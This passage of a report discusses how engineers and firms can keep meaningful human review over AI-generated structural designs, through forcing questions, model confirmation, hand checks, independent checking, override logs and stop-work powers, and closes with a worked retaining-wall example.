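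Later tests of forcing methods have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, that showed people only part of the AI's explanation so they would have to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting text, where a complete solution is easy to check.

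Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions that engineers could easily use. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the AI's draft. Some had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more demanding, and doing both was no better. Participants thought the less effective "what if" question was more helpful, so a firm should not choose its review questions by staff preference.

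In structural design, an engineer can calculate the answer to a "what if" question, which wasn't possible in the writing tasks. For example, she can calculate what happens to a wall if the ground behind it fills with water.

The simplest forcing method for an engineer is the manual estimate already suggested for graduates, written down before she opens the AI's design. But once she has written a figure, she may defend it. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer if they had been more confident in their own, even after the researchers allowed for which of the two was right. A firm could reduce this problem by asking for a range instead of a single figure, and by doing a third calculation when the engineer's estimate and the AI's result differ widely.

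### Confirming what the software is about to calculate

Many of the errors in analysis software began with a wrong description of the structure. An engineer can catch these before the calculation starts by checking the dimensions, supports and loads on a picture of the model. For the bridge girder, this takes a minute or two, and the symbol at each bearing would show whether the model treats the ends as clamped.

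The flat slab in CROSS report 886 shows why a checker may have to inspect a model more than once. The designers modelled the house in three dimensions and then exported the slab to a two-dimensional program. CROSS explains that the export converted the wall above into a line with the same stiffness. The reporter recommended that the checker look at a labelled, solid view of the two-dimensional model. That view would show a concrete beam a storey high, which looks like a harmless line on a plan.

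Confirming a model can also become a habit. An engineer who has clicked "confirm" on two hundred correct models may not look closely at the next one. Software could make her enter the support type herself and then compare her entry with the model, though nobody appears to have tested this in a design office.

### Quick sums and second opinions

A hand check tests whether an answer is roughly right. Suppose an AI specifies four bolts for a connection that transfers 300 kilonewtons. Each bolt carries 75 kilonewtons, and a common 20-millimetre high-strength bolt can carry about 94 kilonewtons in shear, so four bolts is plausible. If the AI had specified two, each would carry 150 kilonewtons, and the design would clearly be wrong.

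If a check like this takes a minute, the engineer can do 360 in six hours. Even if these checks catch only a fifth of the errors, she finds about 0.7 a day, more than three times as many as with full checks of randomly chosen connections. She probably couldn't stay alert through 360 identical sums, but an ordinary spreadsheet could do them for all 400 connections and list the ones that fail. The spreadsheet will miss any kind of error its author did not think of, such as a bolt that nobody can reach with a spanner.

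Hand checks also fail when the engineer makes the same wrong assumption as the AI. An independent check is meant to catch this. After the case of the steel section with wrong data, CROSS likewise stressed the need for different kinds of quality assurance.

People also use "checked" for very different amounts of work. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* distinguishes between a review of the design process, spot checks on critical areas, a basic check for failures that could cause collapse or major damage, and a full check of every element. The designer must check the work first, which makes it harder to leave everything to the checker. A road authority can see from the certificate whether it paid for a full check or a few spot checks.

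Lawrence thinks formal checks are very unlikely to catch every mistake in a building and are only a small part of the solution. He puts more weight on design teams that start with simple models, add detail slowly and keep questioning their own work. This is harder when AI produces a detailed model first. An engineer can still build a simple model afterwards and check whether the two behave the same way, but by then she may be looking for reasons to accept the detailed one.

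### Several layers of checking

Different checks catch different errors, so some researchers combine them. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three layers of checks. The first tests the analysis program on ten standard problems with known answers. The second inspects each new structural model and shows the user its dimensions, supports and loads, which the user must confirm before the analysis starts. The third compares the results with limits from the design code.

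If a design breaks a code limit, the system reports which one and by how much, and the AI tries again, up to ten times. On 44 beams, trusses and frames, this feedback raised the share of runs that met the code limits from 56.8% to 98.6%. Giving the AI more tools, or dividing the work among several AI agents, made no difference without the feedback. About six of the 440 runs never met the limits, and each ended with a warning that left the decision to the engineer.

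These results are good evidence that an ordinary program can correct an AI's code violations. They are much weaker evidence about human judgement, because the researchers replaced the user's confirmations with scripted answers to make the tests repeatable, so no person had to notice a wrong support.

The automatic part of the second layer would not catch the clamped girder either. Its only rule about supports is that the model must have at least one, and a girder with clamped ends has two. The program would then correctly analyse the wrong structure, and the code check would approve a girder sized for a third of the real mid-span moment. The 98.6% figure also does not measure how many designs were safe to build, because the same code checker guided the AI and scored the result.

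The repairs also removed spare strength. The system used about 5.8% less material, and the average of the lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. That leaves plenty of margin in these examples, but spare strength protects people when a wrong input has passed every layer.

### Stated uncertainty and limits of use

A reviewer could choose her 30 checks more easily if the AI flagged the designs it was uncertain about. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier work where seeing a model's confidence score helped people judge when to trust it. In Buçinca's experiment, however, participants who saw a confidence score when the AI was uncertain did not do clearly better than those who saw only an explanation. Example-based explanations had also made no difference to people choosing engine brackets.

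A confidence score can also be wrong where the engineer needs it. Hazards Forum's *AI workshop* warns that a model with few training samples can be highly confident and very wrong. If a model has learned from thousands of straight bridges and five sharply skewed ones, it may report 95% confidence on the next skewed bridge. An engineer could test the scores by comparing them with results. If designs rated 95% are wrong one time in five, she should ignore the rating.

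Written limits of use are cruder but easier to check. A supplier might state that a wall-design tool covers walls up to 6 metres high, in drained soil, with no building within 10 metres. The software can enforce the height limit by blocking designs for taller walls, but a person has to check whether the soil drains.

Limits also go out of date. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* gives the example of a tool that designs to the first generation of Eurocodes, the European design standards. A firm may have to retire the tool when the second generation takes effect, because its calculations would be as accurate as before but follow outdated rules.

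### What the Institution of Structural Engineers asks of users

IStructE's guidance is the most specific for the profession. Its *Calculation models* companion on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, advises engineers to expect the AI to have the abilities of an inexperienced junior and to give it the project's context, including the country and type of structure. It also advises them to break the work into small steps, such as calculating the bending resistance of one beam, and to ask for clause numbers, formulas and definitions. Engineers should also tell the AI which tasks people will do, then challenge its output with the design code open beside them.

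The companion also says that a person, not the AI, should work through the calculations. IStructE based this partly on an answer GPT-4 gave in June 2025, and models have since become far better at calculation. The advice to check references remains more relevant. Bekele (March 2026) wrote in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* that engineers could not yet reliably trace a language model's calculation to a published standard or defend it in a design review. An engineer cannot tell from a correct number alone whether the AI used the current clause or an old one that happens to give the same result for a particular beam.

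The comparison with a junior engineer also has limits. A graduate given work beyond her ability usually hesitates or asks for help, and IStructE itself notes that a language model is unlikely to do either. A reviewer who relies on signs of hesitation to decide what to check won't find them in a confident, neatly written report.

IStructE strongly discourages using AI as the checker. Once an engineer issues work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility. On British trunk roads, the more demanding Category 2 and 3 checks require independence in people, process and tools. The designer must record which language model she used, and the checker should not use the same one, even in a product with a different name. A firm therefore has to find out which model runs in the software it buys.

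For firms, *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends a written risk assessment, review of AI designs by a senior engineer and a clear point of contact for AI. It also recommends keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. This would protect the routine work through which juniors learn, but make them slower than their peers at firms that ignore the advice. The main guide, *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), covers forming a clear idea of how the structure works before opening any analysis software, and avoiding the hidden dangers of default settings.

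IStructE's guidance gives no figure for how many designs a senior engineer can properly review in a day. A firm could follow all of its advice and still give one person 400 connections to review. The guidance does warn that each member of a smaller design team may have a heavier burden and less support.

### Keeping a record of overrides

A log of overrides records what the AI proposed, what the person did instead and why. It can show whether people's objections are sound. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates corrective overrides, which reject wrong advice, from detrimental overrides, which reject right advice. It also classifies accepted advice by whether it was right.

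A log that covers only overrides can mislead because it leaves out the errors engineers missed. Suppose engineers review 1,000 AI designs and override 50, and later checks show that 35 of the overrides were corrective. If the firm then checks 100 of the 950 accepted designs and finds four wrong, there are probably about 38 errors among the accepted designs. Although 70% of the overrides were corrective, the engineers caught only 35 of roughly 73 errors, or just under half.

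How managers use the log matters as much as its contents. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this among the measures that researchers should evaluate. If only overrides need a reason, accepting the software's answer is always less work. For critical decisions, a firm could ask for one sentence of explanation whether staff accept the answer or override it.

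A target for more overrides would also be a poor safeguard, because it would give reviewers a reason to reject sound advice. Green notes that some European guidance creates this incentive by treating a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern about their image led people to reject AI recommendations in favour of their own worse answers. An engineer whose colleagues can read the log might overrule the software to look independent, or accept everything to look efficient. Keeping names out of the monthly summary would reduce both temptations, though investigators would still need the names after an accident.

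### The power to refuse or stop

These checks protect people only if the person who finds a problem can act on it. In the girder lift, the superintendent could not change the crew.

The simplest change is to make the program's assignments for dangerous tasks, such as a lift over water, lapse unless the reviewer approves them. If she were too busy to check one evening, the lift would be delayed instead of going ahead with the wrong crew. Assignments for ordinary tasks could still take effect unless she objects. Requiring approval delays work whenever she forgets to approve a good assignment, so it suits only a short list of dangerous tasks.

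Workers also have to be able to use their right to stop work when the schedule is tight. Bottle writes in *Safety lessons from CROSS-UK reports* that deadlines and commercial pressure should never override safety requirements. A contractor can put this into practice by paying subcontractors for the time they lose when work stops. A crew that earns nothing while an engineer inspects a trench has a strong reason to keep digging. If managers punish stops that turn out to be unnecessary, workers will wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

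Stopping one job may not be enough if the fault is in the software. IStructE recommends that firms have a way to shut down an unsafe AI tool and let staff report concerns, possibly anonymously. Firms should also trace other projects where the same error may have gone unnoticed. If an engineer discovers that a tool has treated blockwork as concrete, the firm needs a record, kept from the start, of every building on which it used that tool.

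### Workers' part in choosing site systems

Workers can shape a site system more easily before the contractor has bought it. The people who dig the trenches know where the lorries park, so they can tell which camera will be blocked for half the day. A superintendent can say which facts about her crews are missing from the records. Before anyone signs a contract, the workers and superintendent could try the system for two weeks alongside the existing arrangements and list what it misses.

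Workers should also help set the alarm threshold, because they face the danger if it is too high and the interruptions if it is too low. Software cannot decide how to balance the two. Workers might accept more alarms near the excavators than around the site office.

Green's proposal for governments could be adapted to a construction site. The contractor would explain in writing what the system decides, who can overrule it and whether managers will use its data to measure productivity. Workers' representatives would then have to approve the system before it was used. Workers have little control if they can only comment on a system the contractor has already bought. The process takes time, and workers on short subcontracts may leave before it finishes, so the representatives need to include people who will stay.

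### Reviewing one retaining wall

Suppose an AI agent designs a 4-metre concrete retaining wall with a delivery yard behind it and a public footpath in front. The firm gives the wall a full check because people will walk beneath it. The figures in this example are invented, and the calculations leave out the design code's safety factors.

Before opening the design, the engineer spends five minutes on an estimate. The formula ½KγH² gives a force of 48 kilonewtons from dry gravel on each metre of wall. Lorries in the yard add about 13, so she writes down "about 60, much more if there is water".

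The software then shows her the model it is about to analyse. The height and the base are right, but the list of loads contains only the gravel. She adds the lorries and runs the analysis. It gives a push of 61 kilonewtons, and every code check passes.

Although her estimate now agrees with the AI's answer, she still lists the design's assumptions. One is that there is no water behind the wall, and the only evidence for this is two boreholes from a dry August. The software reports 96% confidence, but according to the supplier that figure measures how closely the wall resembles earlier designs, so it doesn't show whether there is water behind this one.

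She calculates by hand how water would affect the wall. The wall and the gravel resting on its base weigh about 196 kilonewtons per metre when dry, and friction under the base can resist a sideways force of about half that weight. Water pushes on the back of the wall and pushes up from underneath, which reduces the friction.

| Water behind the wall | Push on the wall (kilonewtons per metre) | Resistance to sliding (kilonewtons per metre) |
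|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 98 |
| Halfway up | 76 | 86 |
| To the top | 120 | 75 |

If the water reached the top, the wall would slide onto the footpath. The design therefore depends on the drain behind the wall, which the AI has drawn as a standard detail.

A second engineer now checks the wall independently. He gets the drawings, the soil report and the site survey, but not the first engineer's calculations, and he uses a different analysis program and no AI. His figures for the wall match hers. He also compares the drain with the survey and finds that its outlet is 300 millimetres below the bed of the ditch it is meant to empty into, so the water could not flow away.

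The first engineer rejects the design. She moves the outlet to a lower drain nearby and widens the base so that the wall keeps a proper safety margin even if the pipe partly blocks and water rises halfway up the wall. She records the AI's version, her changes and her reasons in the log. She also asks for a tube behind the wall to measure the water level over the first winter, to help the firm judge whether the wider base was necessary. Her work has taken about an hour and the independent check half a day, far more than the firm could spend on each of 400 connections.

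Three months later, a crew is ready to place gravel behind the finished wall. The site software marks the task as clear to start because the concrete has reached its required strength. The foreman sees that nobody has connected the new outlet and that rain is already collecting behind the wall. He stops the work without asking head office, and the crew is still paid under the contract while they wait for the pipe.
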